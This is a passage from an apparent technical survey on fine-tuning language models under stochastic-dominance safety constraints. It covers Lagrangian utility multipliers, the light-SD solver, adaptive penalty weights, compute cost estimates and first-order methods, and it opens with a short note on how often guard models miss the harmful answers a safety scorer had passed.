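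A second scorer helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, two open guard models, missed 15 and 16 of the 30 harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed. If the errors had been independent, Llama-Guard-3 would have missed only about three. Lee and colleagues therefore also recommend a human audit of answers from late in training. Their audit found ten harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed, and none of the language model judges they tried, including frontier models, caught more than one of them.

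## Solving the constraint with a learned utility function

An ordinary Lagrangian for the second-order floor would need infinitely many multipliers, one for each threshold η. Write

gap(η) = E[(η − X)₊] − E[(η − Y)₊]

for the amount by which the new model's expected shortfall exceeds the reference's. The constraint requires gap(η) ≤ 0 for every η.

Most thresholds don't need to be checked. As η rises, each expected shortfall grows at a rate equal to its distribution function, so the gap between the shortfalls widens where F_X(η) is above F_Y(η) and narrows where it is below. The gap can therefore reach a maximum only where the two distribution functions cross or coincide. *Higher-Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints in Optimization* (Lakshmanan, Pichler and Kopa, 2025) uses a general version of this fact to reduce the check to finitely many test points. But the crossings move whenever the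 model changes, so a developer can't list them before training, and the solver has to find the relevant thresholds during training.

### A utility function as the multiplier

Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2004), in *Optimization with stochastic dominance constraints*, showed that the infinitely many multipliers combine into one utility function. Let z stand for whatever the optimiser can change, such as the weights of a portfolio, and let f(z) be the objective. The outcome X depends on z, while the benchmark Y is fixed. If μ is a set of nonnegative weights spread over the thresholds between two limits a and b, the Lagrangian is

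f(z) − ∫ gap(η) dμ(η).

Moving the expectations outside the integral gives

f(z) + E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)], where u(x) = −∫ (η − x)₊ dμ(η).

Each function −(η − x)₊ is nondecreasing and concave in x, so u is too. The slope of u at x is the total weight on thresholds above x. Suppose μ puts a weight of 2 on threshold 0 and 1 on threshold 2. Then u rises by 3 per point below 0, by 1 per point between 0 and 2, and not at all above 2. Safe RLHF uses a single multiplier instead, which makes u a straight line.

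The solver maximises this Lagrangian over z and minimises it over u. If X dominates Y, then E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every permitted u, so the minimum is at u = 0 and leaves f(z) unchanged. If the gap is positive at even one threshold, increasing the weight there without limit drives the Lagrangian towards minus infinity. No finite gain in f can offset this, so the full Lagrangian enforces the constraint rather than just discouraging violations.

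Under suitable conditions, a utility function û solves the minimisation. The best permitted decision then maximises f(z) + E[û(X)], and E[û(X)] equals E[û(Y)] at that decision. The constrained problem thus has the same solution as an ordinary problem with a risk-averse utility added to the objective. The benchmark and the original objective determine û, so nobody has to choose it in advance.

One condition is that some decision satisfies every inequality with room to spare. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2013) explain in *Exact penalization, level function method, and modified cutting-plane method for stochastic programs* why this fails when η ranges over all numbers. When η is below the benchmark's lowest outcome, the benchmark's shortfall is zero, and no decision can have a smaller shortfall. The usual remedy is to set the lower limit a above that lowest outcome.

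This remedy weakens the safety floor because a model can pass even if a few of its answers are very bad. The reference model in the opening example has scores of 0, 2, 4 and 6, so its expected shortfall at a threshold of 1 is 0.25. If we check only thresholds from 1 to 6, a new model that scores 8 on 99% of its answers and −24 on the other 1% passes, because it has the same shortfall at 1 and smaller ones at the higher thresholds. Checking all thresholds would rule it out. Lowering the minimum threshold a from 1 to 0.01 reduces the damage, because the bad 1% could then score no lower than −0.24.

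For a finite sample of outcomes, Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by rewriting the inequalities without the (·)₊ function, so that the left-hand side can fall below zero. The inequalities can then be satisfied with room to spare if some decision dominates the benchmark in the first order and has a strictly better worst outcome.

### Linear programs and their size

Before 2023, most solvers turned the constraint into a linear program, a problem in which the objective and all constraints are linear. Suppose X takes N equally likely values x₁, …, x_N and the benchmark takes N values y₁, …, y_N. Checking the thresholds y₁, …, y_N is enough, as it was for the four-answer models. The remaining difficulty is the kink in (y_k − x_i)₊. The standard formulation removes it by adding a variable s_ik for every pair of outcomes, with

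s_ik ≥ 0, s_ik ≥ y_k − x_i, and (1/N) · Σᵢ s_ik ≤ E[(y_k − Y)₊] for every k.

The first two conditions make s_ik at least as large as the amount by which outcome i misses threshold y_k, and the third limits the average miss. With 512 outcomes on each side, this adds 262,144 variables.

A later formulation by James Luedtke describes dominance differently. X dominates the benchmark Y in the second order if and only if one can pair every outcome of X with a mixture of benchmark outcomes whose mean is no higher than that outcome, with the mixtures together using up each benchmark outcome's probability exactly. For model B, with scores of 1, 3, 3 and 6, the 1 goes with an equal mixture of 0 and 2. Each 3 goes with a mixture of a quarter 0, a quarter 2 and half 4, which has a mean of 2.5, and the 6 goes with the 6. Luedtke's program needs only about N inequalities, but it still needs a variable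 for the share of each benchmark outcome in each mixture, so the number of variables again grows as N².

First-order dominance is even harder because the program has to count how many outcomes miss each threshold. Counting requires variables restricted to 0 or 1, and such mixed-integer programs take much longer to solve than linear programs of the same size.

Cutting-plane methods keep the problem smaller by adding inequalities only as needed. They solve the problem with the current inequalities, look for violated thresholds, and add linear inequalities that exclude that solution. Sun and colleagues add a dominance inequality only at the threshold with the largest gap, and in their tests this ran faster than an earlier method that added one for every threshold. But these linear inequalities are safe only if the outcomes are concave in z. For a neural network, they could exclude good solutions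 along with bad ones.

All of these methods also use a sample fixed in advance. If the sample is small, the solution may satisfy the constraint on the sampled outcomes but violate it on the distribution they came from.

### The Light Stochastic Dominance Solver

Hanjun Dai and colleagues (not the Safe RLHF team) designed the Light Stochastic Dominance Solver, or light-SD, to avoid the extra variables and the fixed sample. At every step, it draws fresh outcomes and looks for a utility function that exposes the current violations. That function stands in for the unlimited set of utilities in the exact Lagrangian. For second-order dominance, one step goes as follows.

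1. Draw N outcomes from the current decision and N from the benchmark.
2. Sort the two samples into a single list of 2N candidate thresholds.
3. Move up the list and compute both average shortfalls at each value. From one value to the next, a shortfall grows by the distance between them times the fraction of outcomes already passed, so a single pass is enough.
4. Subtract to get the gap at each value. Put weight on the thresholds where the gap is positive, with the weights adding up to one. These weights define u.
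5. Change z in the direction that increases f(z) plus the sample average of u(X).

Checking only the sampled values loses nothing, because the sampled gap is a straight line between neighbouring values and so reaches its maximum at one of them. In theory, all the weight in step 4 should go on the threshold with the largest gap. In practice, Dai and colleagues spread it evenly over all the violated thresholds in the list, which gives

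u(x) = −(1/m) · Σⱼ (ηⱼ − x)₊

for m violated thresholds η₁, …, η_m. They argue that this change preserves convergence, although it gives a tiny violation the same weight as a large one. The minus sign matters. Their paper omits it from one definition of the permitted functions and includes it in a later one, and only with it does u reward higher outcomes.

Take model A from the opening example, with scores of −2, 4, 5 and 8. Treating its four scores and the reference's as the samples gives these shortfalls:

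| Threshold η | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's shortfall | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.75 | 4.25 |
| Reference's shortfall | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3 | 5 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 |

The largest gap is 0.5, and it holds for every η from 0 to 2. The two violated thresholds in the list are 0 and 2, so each gets a weight of one half:

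u(x) = −½ · (0 − x)₊ − ½ · (2 − x)₊.

Model A's score of −2 has a utility of −3 and its other scores have a utility of 0, for an average of −0.75. The reference's score of 0 has a utility of −1 and its other scores have a utility of 0, for an average of −0.25. Model A's average minus the reference's is −0.5, which is the gap with its sign reversed.

The slope of u is 1 at −2 and 0 at 4, 5 and 8, so the penalty pushes only the worst score up. If f is the mean score, raising any score by one point adds 0.25 to f, and raising the worst one adds another 0.25 through u. Once the worst score reaches 0, model A's scores are 0, 4, 5 and 8. Model A then no longer violates any threshold, so the penalty disappears and the next step depends only on f.

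The update in step 5 multiplies the slope of u at each outcome by the rate at which that outcome changes with z. This rate exists for portfolio returns because they vary smoothly with the amounts invested. A language model's sampled answers are discrete text, so fine-tuning requires a different gradient estimate.

For first-order dominance, light-SD compares the fractions of outcomes at or below each candidate threshold. The natural utility is then a step function, which jumps at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so it has no useful slope. Dai and colleagues replace the step with the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped curve. This gives the optimiser a direction near the threshold, but it makes the constraint approximate.

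### The convergence guarantee

The convergence theorem for the second-order case assumes that f is concave in z and that every outcome is too, whatever the random circumstances. It also assumes limits on how steeply both can change. Let ℓ(z) be the objective after the solver has chosen the worst utility with a total weight of at most one. After T steps, with probability 1 − δ, the average of the solver's decisions has an expected ℓ within an amount of order

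(|a| + |b| + √log(1/δ)) / √N + 1/√T

of the best possible value. The second term is the ordinary error of gradient methods, and more steps reduce it. The first comes from choosing the utility with only N outcomes on each side, and only larger batches reduce it.

This first error biases the solver toward finding violations that don't exist. Even if X and Y have exactly the same distribution, two finite samples from them will differ, and the new model's sample will usually look worse at some threshold. The solver searches for such thresholds. To make both errors shrink at the same rate, N has to grow in proportion to T.

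The theorem does not apply to neural networks, because neither the reward nor the scores are concave in the parameters. Even where it applies, it shows only that ℓ is nearly as large as possible, which does not guarantee that the decision meets the dominance constraint.

### Results on portfolios and warehouses

The clearest gain is in computation. Light-SD's memory use grows in proportion to the sample size N, as does its work per step, apart from a logarithmic factor for sorting. Dai and colleagues estimate that the linear programs need memory of order N² and computation of order N³ per iteration. Doubling the sample therefore roughly doubles the work per step for light-SD and multiplies it by eight for a linear program.

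To measure violations, they drew thresholds uniformly between a and b and reported the share at which the new shortfall exceeded the benchmark's. This index doesn't measure the size of the violations, so a large failure confined to a narrow range of low thresholds would barely raise it.

One test of light-SD used a small portfolio problem with a known answer, consisting of eight assets, 22 years of annual returns and an equally weighted benchmark with an expected return of 10.6%. The best portfolio under the second-order constraint returns 11.00%, and both light-SD and the linear program found it with no violations. Under the first-order constraint, the best possible return is only 10.65%. Light-SD came within 0.19% of that figure but violated the constraint at 5.37% of thresholds, probably because of the smoothing. The second-order constraint therefore allowed a gain of 0.4 percentage points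 over the benchmark, while the first-order constraint allowed only about 0.05.

The larger test used daily returns of 20, 50 or 100 NASDAQ stocks from January 2015 to May 2022. Dai and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to the returns, gave every method samples from it, and evaluated the portfolios on the actual returns. Light-SD had almost no violations in most runs and earned relatively high returns. The older methods occasionally earned more but violated the constraint much more often. With 100 stocks, light-SD's portfolio had a slightly higher standard deviation than the benchmark (1.16 against 1.12) but a smaller maximum loss (7.49 against 8.89). A dominance constraint allows this because it doesn't penalise variation above the thresholds.

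In the third problem, warehouses had to supply regions with uncertain demand at the lowest transport cost. The supply at each warehouse had to dominate the demand assigned to it. After an hour on a graphics processor, light-SD violated the second-order constraint at no more than 0.05% of thresholds on networks of three sizes. On the largest network, which had 100 regions, the older methods either failed to find a plan that met the constraint or found expensive ones. An hour on ordinary processors was enough for light-SD on the smaller networks, but on the largest it produced a plan costing about 16% more than the one from the graphics processor.

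Light-SD converged in about 10,000 steps with batches of 512, or roughly five million sampled outcomes. The older methods used at most 512 samples, because larger programs would not finish within the hour. Light-SD's advantage therefore comes partly from its ability to use far more data. This helps most when sampling takes almost no compute, as with a fitted distribution of stock returns. Answers from a language model take much more compute to produce and score.

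### A fixed weight makes the constraint a penalty

In the exact Lagrangian, the weight on a violated threshold can grow without limit. Light-SD's weights always add up to one. With all of the weight on the worst threshold, its objective is therefore

f(z) − max(0, largest gap),

so a decision can violate the constraint and still win if it gains enough in f.

Suppose model A earns 0.6 more reward than the best model that meets the floor. Its largest gap is 0.5, so it is still 0.1 ahead after the penalty, and the solver would choose it despite its score of −2. The outcome also depends on the reward's units, which it shouldn't. Multiplying every helpfulness reward by ten doesn't change what people prefer, but it weakens the safety floor by raising model A's advantage to 6 while leaving the penalty at 0.5.

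This matters less in the portfolio problems, because f and X are both returns in the same units. The low violation rates suggest that the weight was sufficient there, but they are weak evidence that it would be sufficient for language models, where separate networks with unrelated scales produce the reward and the safety score.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge the limitation in an appendix. They multiply the penalty by a number λ, which they set to one for simplicity and say users can tune. They also give a sufficient value. If f always lies between −C and C, then λ ≥ 2C/ε ensures that no decision whose largest gap exceeds ε can beat the best permitted one. The penalty on such a decision is more than 2C, which pushes its total below −C, the lowest value f can take. But this λ can be very large. For rewards between −5 and 5 and a tolerance of 0.01, it is 1,000. A false gap of 0.05 from an unlucky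 batch would then subtract 50 units of reward.

A much smaller weight may be enough. Sun and colleagues prove that, for finite samples and a bounded set of permitted decisions, the constrained problem has the same solutions as one that penalises the largest gap, once the penalty's weight exceeds some finite value. The proof requires a concave objective, concave outcomes and a decision that strictly satisfies the rewritten inequalities. Their estimate of the sufficient weight is larger when the objective can change quickly, and smaller when some decision satisfies the constraint by a wide margin.

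Since these quantities are hard to know in advance, Sun and colleagues suggest finding the weight by trial. One starts with a guess, solves the penalised problem and checks the largest gap. If the gap is above the tolerance, one multiplies the weight by ten and solves again. Under their assumptions, the search ends after finitely many rounds.

Repeating a whole training run several times would be expensive for a language model. The alternative is to adjust λ during training, as Safe RLHF does, with a rule such as

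λ ← max(0, λ + α · (largest gap − ε)),

where α is a step size and ε is the tolerated gap. The policy then maximises f(z) + λ · (E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)]). This restores what the fixed weight removed, because any set of nonnegative weights is a total, λ, multiplied by weights that add up to one. The inner step decides which thresholds deserve attention, and λ decides how much the violations count.

Model A loses its advantage of 0.6 once λ exceeds 1.2. With α = 1 and ε = 0.05, the first update raises λ from 1 to 1.45. The penalty becomes 0.725, so model A falls behind the best permitted model.

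The tolerance absorbs the false violations that finite samples produce, which would otherwise push λ upwards even when the two models were identical. It also allows λ to fall. If the thresholds include the reference's lowest score, the gap there can't be negative, so with ε = 0 the largest gap is never below zero and λ never falls.

Neither method of raising the weight is guaranteed to work for neural networks. However large the weight, training could end with a policy that violates the floor, or with one that meets the floor but earns poor reward. The trained model's scores therefore still need to be checked on fresh samples.

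### Searching for a model that no other dominates

Cen and colleagues, whose group overlaps with light-SD's, use the same inner step for a different purpose. They drop the objective f and the fixed reference, and look for a model that no other available model dominates. They measure the comparison between two models by the largest gap,

Ω(X, Y) = the maximum of E[(η − X)₊] − E[(η − Y)₊] over η from a to b.

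A negative value means that X has the smaller shortfall at every threshold in the range, and its absolute value is the smallest difference between the two shortfalls. With thresholds from 1 to 7, Ω against the reference is −0.25 for model B and 0.5 for model A.

The Learning with Stochastic Dominance algorithm starts from some model and takes gradient steps that reduce Ω against a copy of that model. When the sampled Ω falls to −ε/2 or below, the improved model replaces the copy and the search continues. If the steps run out before that happens, the algorithm stops and returns the copy. Every replacement lowers the shortfall across the whole range, and a shortfall can't go below zero, so the number of replacements is limited. For second-order dominance with concave outcomes, Cen and colleagues prove that the search ends within about 1/ε² gradient steps, apart from logarithmic factors, and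 returns a model that no other model beats by more than ε at every threshold. Each step also needs a batch of order 1/ε² samples.

The lower limit a matters even more here than in light-SD. If a were 0, the reference's shortfall at that threshold would be zero, so no model could have a negative Ω against it. The search would stop at once, and Model B would never replace the reference, even though B dominates it. So a must be above the lowest scores of the model the search is trying to improve.

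For fine-tuning, dropping f means the outcome has to measure everything the developer wants. If the method were applied to a safety score alone, nothing in its objective would preserve helpfulness. The method is better suited to problems with a single score, such as a classifier's loss or a game-playing agent's return, and Cen and colleagues tested both.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, a 20-layer network trained with 30 random seeds reached 91.2% accuracy, compared with 91.4% under ordinary training. Its average test loss was 0.293, compared with 0.339. This is evidence that the inner step can train a neural network, a case the theorem doesn't cover. The lower loss at nearly the same accuracy suggests the network makes fewer confident mistakes, though the average loss alone can't confirm that.

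Their reinforcement-learning test is closer to fine-tuning, because in both the policy determines which outcomes occur. In CliffWalking, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal beside a cliff. It earns +1 for arriving and −1 for falling, and random slips sometimes move it in a direction it didn't choose. The shortest path runs along the edge, while a detour is slower but safer. Ordinary policy-gradient training and the dominance method produced policies with almost equal expected returns, 0.479 and 0.484. But the dominance-trained policy fell less often and had a consistently smaller expected shortfall.

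Cen and colleagues tuned the slips and the discount on later rewards so that the two routes had similar expected returns. An agent that maximises expected return therefore has almost no reason to prefer either route, while the dominance method reliably favours the safer one. The experiment doesn't show how much return the method would give up if the safer route returned much less on average.

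## Applying the solver to a language model, and what it costs to run

Fine-tuning can only change how often the model gives a particular answer, not that answer's score. Light-SD adjusts the returns of a portfolio, so the solver needs a different gradient for a language model.

### Rewarding each answer for its safety utility

Reinforcement learning has a standard identity for this situation. For any function h of the prompt and answer,

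∇E[h(x, y)] = E[h(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x)],

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Training can estimate the right-hand side from sampled answers, by making each one more probable in proportion to its value of h. With a second-order floor, leaving aside the KL penalty,

h(x, y) = r(x, y) + λ · u(s(x, y)).

Each answer receives its helpfulness reward plus a weighted utility for its safety score. The reference's term, E[u(Y)], drops out of the gradient because the policy doesn't affect it. The solver still uses the reference scores to choose u.

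Only the slope of u at each outcome matters for a portfolio, but its level also matters for a language model. Model A's answers in the opening example scored −2, 4, 5 and 8, and the solver gave them utilities of −3, 0, 0 and 0. Training code usually subtracts the average utility to reduce noise, which leaves −2.25 for the worst answer and 0.75 for each of the others. The update therefore makes the worst answer less likely and the other three more likely. If the worst answer had scored −10, its utility would have been −11 and the update would have discouraged it much more strongly.

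Cen and colleagues used this gradient for their CliffWalking agent, replacing s with the agent's total return. They wrote u as a penalty, so their update has the opposite sign. The first-order method of Chittepu and colleagues has a similar form, in which λ multiplies a staircase function of the answer's cost. This function gives an answer credit for each chosen cost quantile that its cost doesn't exceed.

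### The training loop

Combining this gradient with light-SD's search for violated thresholds and an adaptive λ gives the following procedure.

Before training:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the reference model, score their safety, and store both the text and the scores.
2. Choose the thresholds' limits a and b, the tolerance ε, the KL coefficient β and a starting value for λ. Start the policy at π₀.

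At each step:

3. Draw a batch of prompts and let the current policy answer them.
4. Compute the reward r, the safety score s and the ratio log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) for each answer.
5. Merge the new safety scores with the stored reference scores for the same prompts, sort them, and compute the gap at each value between a and b.
6. Spread a total weight of one over the violated thresholds, which defines u. If there are none, set u to zero.
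7. Give each answer the signal r + λ · u(s) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), subtract a baseline such as the average signal of the other answers to that prompt, and update the policy.
8. Set λ ← max(0, λ + α · (largest gap − ε)).

After training, the developer tests the final model on fresh answers.

The stored scores remain valid throughout fine-tuning because the reference model never changes. If the developer retrains the safety scorer, they have to rescore the stored text but not regenerate it. Storing the scores by prompt also prevents a batch of unusually hard prompts from looking like a violation.

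Even with storage, π₀ has to stay available during training because the KL penalty requires its probability for each new answer. If the floor comes from a different model, such as a safer assistant, the developer can unload that model after the first step.

The scaling in step 7 needs care. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average signal from each answer's signal, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that adding the reward and constraint terms before this normalisation couples the multipliers, because all the terms are then divided by the same standard deviation. Increasing λ therefore also reduces the influence of the reward. *Faithful GRPO* (2026), on models that reason about images, instead normalises each signal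 separately before combining them.

Separate normalisation creates a new problem for a second-order floor because it removes information about how bad an answer is. In a group with utilities of −3, 0, 0 and 0, the worst answer's normalised signal is −1.73. If that answer had scored −20 instead of −2, its utility would be −21, but its normalised signal would still be −1.73. It is safer to subtract the group average from the utilities and divide by the same constant for every prompt.

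### The floor is linear in the policy

The problem has a simple structure if we treat every probability π(y|x) as a number that the developer can set freely. The policy's expected shortfall at a threshold η is then

E[(η − S(π))₊] = the average over prompts of Σ_y π(y|x) · (η − s(x, y))₊.

The factor (η − s(x, y))₊ doesn't depend on the policy, so each dominance inequality is linear in the policy's probabilities. This holds however irregular the scorer is, whereas the portfolio theory needed concave outcomes. Linearity also means that if two policies meet the floor, a policy that chooses between them at random for each prompt does too.

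First-order constraints are also linear, because P(S(π) ≤ η) is the sum of the probabilities of the answers that score at most η. A policy can adjust the probability of each answer continuously, so the problem doesn't need the zero-or-one variables that made first-order portfolio problems hard.

The KL penalty then gives the best policy an explicit form. Fix u, now including its weight λ, and define

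π_u(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) + u(s(x, y))) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and substituting for r + u shows that, for each prompt, the expected value of r + u minus the KL penalty equals

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_u).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π = π_u. So if u* is the optimal utility, the optimal policy is

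π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) + u*(s(x, y))) / β).

Huang and colleagues derived the same formula for constraints on averages, where u is a straight line with slope λ, so each extra point of safety multiplies an answer's probability by the same factor before normalisation. Under a second-order floor, the factor is largest at the lowest scores and is one above the highest threshold with positive weight.

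A case with one prompt, four possible answers and β = 1 shows the difference. The average constraint requires a mean safety score of at least 3, the reference's mean.

| Answer | Safety score | Reward | Reference | No constraint | Average constraint | Second-order floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 0 | 2.08 | 10.0% | 34.8% | 19.4% | 10.0% |
| Crude | 2 | 0 | 30.0% | 13.0% | 11.2% | 18.0% |
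| Refusal | 4 | 0 | 40.0% | 17.4% | 23.1% | 24.0% |
| Careful | 4 | 1.39 | 20.0% | 34.8% | 46.3% | 48.0% |
| Expected reward | | | 0.49 | 1.21 | 1.04 | 0.87 |

The average constraint lets dangerous answers almost double because careful answers replace crude ones and keep the mean at 3. The second-order floor holds dangerous answers at 10%. Its utility is −0.78 · (2 − s)₊, which subtracts 1.57 from the dangerous answer's reward and nothing from the others. The policy can still replace many of the reference's refusals with careful answers. It gets less reward than under the average constraint but much more than the reference.

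The linearity is an older result. In *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*, Haskell and Jain (2012) studied agents that make a long series of decisions. They described a policy by the fraction of time it spends on each combination of situation and action, and showed that a second-order constraint is linear in those fractions. The problem becomes a linear program, and the multiplier is again a concave utility added to the reward. For a language model, the situation is the prompt, the action is the whole answer, and the fraction is the prompt's frequency times π(y|x). But Haskell and Jain's program has no KL penalty, and a language model has too many possible answers to list.

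### Finding the utility before training

The explicit formula suggests a shortcut. Substituting π_u into the Lagrangian leaves a function of u alone:

β · E[log E₀[exp((r + u(s)) / β)]] − E[u(Y)],

where the outer expectation in the first term is over prompts and E₀ is over the reference's answers to each prompt. This function is convex in the weights that define u, and a developer can estimate it from stored reference answers. Minimising it gives u*, and one ordinary fine-tuning run with the reward r + u*(s) does the rest.

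Huang and colleagues designed this two-stage method for average constraints. They illustrated the first stage with 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the multiplier converged quickly. Extending the method to a dominance floor would mean fitting a multiplier for each threshold on a grid instead of one for each average constraint.

The estimate is unreliable when β is small. At β = 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's influence by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a handful of stored answers can determine the result. The sample may also contain none of the rare answers that the floor is meant to control. In addition, the formula describes the ideal policy, which fine-tuning only approximates. A utility fitted in advance therefore seems more useful as a starting point for the training loop than as a replacement for it.

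### Why the guarantees weaken for neural networks

Developers can't set the probabilities freely. They adjust a network's parameters, and the probabilities depend on these in a complicated way. Two parameter settings may each give a good policy while the setting halfway between them produces nonsense, so fine-tuning lacks the concavity that light-SD's convergence theorem requires. Cen and colleagues' convexity argument doesn't apply either, because it assumes that the parameters don't affect the probability of drawing each sample, but in fine-tuning they affect only these probabilities.

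Part of the theory still holds approximately. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains language models to write database queries, bounds the difference between the constrained optimum and the value that the Lagrangian method aims for. The bound depends mainly on how closely the network can imitate an arbitrary policy, and the difference would be zero if the network could represent every policy. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025), on making models forget selected material, argues that modern models are usually expressive enough for the approximation to be good. A good approximation means that suitable multipliers nearly solve the problem, but training may still fail to find them or the policy that goes with them.

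Alternating updates can also fail in much simpler problems. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, give the example of one player choosing x to maximise a product xy while another chooses y to minimise it. The solution is x = y = 0, but simultaneous gradient steps spiral away from it. With a step size of 0.1, the distance from the solution grows about 145-fold in 1,000 steps. In such problems, theory can guarantee convergence for the average of all the steps but not for the last one, which is little help in fine-tuning because developers deploy the last model.

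Li and colleagues reduce the circling by predicting the next gradient and using it to correct each update. They prove that the last policy converges to the optimum when the probabilities can be set freely. For neural networks, they prove only that it gets close, with a gap that depends on sampling error and on the policies the network can't represent.

Their constraints are averages, and so is the expected shortfall at one threshold, so a floor on a finite grid of thresholds fits their framework with one constraint per threshold. In their example step sizes, 100 constraints require steps one tenth as large as one constraint does. Their proof also assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint by a margin.

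### No slack at the starting point

The reference has no such room, because the two models are identical when training starts and gap(η) is zero at every threshold. A policy that draws two answers from the reference and gives the safer one may still have room. If an answer to some prompt scores at or below η with probability F, the safer of two does so with probability F², which is smaller unless F is 0 or 1. In the four-answer example, this policy reduces dangerous answers from 10% to 1% and the expected shortfall at threshold 2 from 0.2 to 0.02. A developer can make the same calculation from the stored reference scores.

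As the threshold falls to the reference's lowest score, the reference's expected shortfall falls to zero, leaving no room for a policy to improve on it. In the example, the expected shortfall at a threshold of 0.1 is only 0.01, so no policy can improve on it by more than that.

This matters because the available room limits the multipliers. Let f* be the objective, reward minus KL penalty, at the best permitted policy. Let another policy have the objective f̄ and a shortfall at least ξ below the reference's at every threshold. With the optimal multipliers, no policy has a Lagrangian above f*, so

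total weight on the thresholds ≤ (f* − f̄) / ξ.

As ξ approaches zero, this limit disappears. Finite optimal multipliers still exist when there are finitely many possible answers, because the inequalities are linear and the reference gives every answer some probability. But the multipliers can be very large. If the dangerous answer in the example scored 1.99 instead of 0, the same penalty of 1.57 would require a weight of 157 instead of 0.78. An adaptive λ could take a long time to reach that weight and might then overshoot it.

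One remedy is the tolerance ε, which allows gap(η) to be as high as ε. The reference then satisfies the constraint with ε to spare at every threshold, as *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* notes for its own constraint. If fine-tuning can raise the objective by at most 2 and ε is 0.01, the total weight can't exceed 200.

In the four-answer example, a tolerance of ε = 0.01 would allow dangerous answers to rise from 10% to at most 10.5%, because the constraint at threshold 2 still applies. The tolerance matters more for answers worse than any the reference gives. It would allow one answer in 1,000 to score 10 points below the reference's minimum, or one in 100 to score one point below it.

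The other remedy, from portfolio theory, is to set the lowest threshold, a, above the reference's minimum score. This creates slack in the constraint only if some other policy is strictly better than the reference across the remaining range, and it can allow answers that score far below that minimum. A small tolerance with a low value of a therefore seems safer than no tolerance with a high one.

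### What a run costs

The dominance calculation takes almost no time. Generating the answers, scoring them and updating the model take nearly all the computation. *Order-Grad* (Parmas, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method that sorts a batch of rewards, weights them by rank and then makes an ordinary policy update. For batches of around 10,000 rewards, the extra calculation took about a millisecond.

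The light-SD runs of Dai and colleagues, with about 10,000 steps and batches of 512, give a rough idea of the scale. If a language model needed as many samples and its answers averaged 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), it would generate

10,000 × 512 × 500 ≈ 2.6 billion tokens.

The number of steps is a guess. Fine-tuning starts from a capable model instead of a random portfolio, which should reduce the steps needed, but its gradient estimates are much noisier. Answer length matters just as much, since a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens per answer would generate about 51 billion tokens in total.

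By a common rule of thumb, running a network with P parameters takes about 2P arithmetic operations per token, and a training update takes about 6P. If all the models are the same size, the work for each generated token is roughly as follows.

| Task | Operations per token | Also part of ordinary RLHF? |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the answer | 2P | Yes |
| Scoring helpfulness | 2P | Yes |
| Scoring safety | 2P | No |
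| Reference probabilities for the KL penalty | 2P | Yes |
| Updating the policy | 6P | Yes |

With models of 7 billion parameters, processing 2.6 billion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations in total. A processor that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 170 hours. The real time would be longer because a model generates its answers one token at a time, which uses the hardware inefficiently. Generation therefore also takes a larger share of the time than the table indicates.

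A batch of 512 answers, such as eight for each of 64 prompts, is ordinary in reinforcement learning on language models. For the same batch size and number of steps, the floor adds about a sixth to the arithmetic of ordinary RLHF and almost nothing to that of Safe RLHF, which already scores every answer for safety. Storing the reference's answers keeps the difference small. A store of 128,000 answers, as large as the one Huang and colleagues used, would contain about 64 million tokens, or 2.5% of the total. Sampling as many fresh reference answers as new ones at every step would double the generation.

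Enforcing the floor takes much more compute if finding violations reliably requires larger batches. The theory for light-SD suggests a batch size that grows in proportion to the number of steps. With 10,000 answers per batch over 10,000 steps, the model would generate 50 billion tokens, about 20 times the first estimate.

Reusing recent scores could avoid some of this computation. The last 20 batches of 512 contain 10,240 safety scores, which the solver could use to choose u without generating more samples. Cen and colleagues suggest reusing earlier samples in a similar way to represent their moving benchmark. The older scores would come from slightly different versions of the policy, so this works best when the policy changes slowly.

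No published experiment appears to have trained a large language model under a second-order dominance constraint, so these estimates remain untested. Cen and colleagues trained a policy with second-order comparisons, but only in a small grid world. Parmas and colleagues trained language models on mathematics problems using rank-based rewards. In one test, they rewarded correct solutions and penalised length, giving different ranks different weights. Answers became much shorter with little loss of accuracy, while adding the two rewards together worked poorly. Rewards based on sorted outcomes can therefore work for language models, but this method optimises a chosen weighting and doesn't require the model to dominate a reference.

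## First-order versions tested on language models

Two methods use first-order comparisons to fine-tune language models with billions of parameters. Alignment via Optimal Transport (AOT), from 2024, compares how strongly two models prefer good answers to bad ones. Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), published by Chittepu and colleagues in March 2026, compares costs, so it is much closer to a safety floor. Both measure first-order violations by sorting two samples and comparing them rank by rank.

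### Matching two samples by rank

When the fine-tuned model's score X doesn't dominate the reference's score Y in the first order, we can add up the amounts by which X's quantiles fall below Y's:

V(X, Y) = ∫ (Q_Y(p) − Q_X(p))₊ dp, with p running from 0 to 1.

This is zero exactly when X dominates Y. For two samples of equal size, one sorts both, matches the scores by rank and averages the amounts by which X's scores fall short of Y's. Model A from the opening example scored −2, 4, 5 and 8 against the reference's 0, 2, 4 and 6. Only its lowest score falls short, by 2, so V is 2/4, or 0.5. Model B scored 1, 3, 3 and 6 and falls short only at the third rank, by 1, so its V is 1/4, or 0.25.

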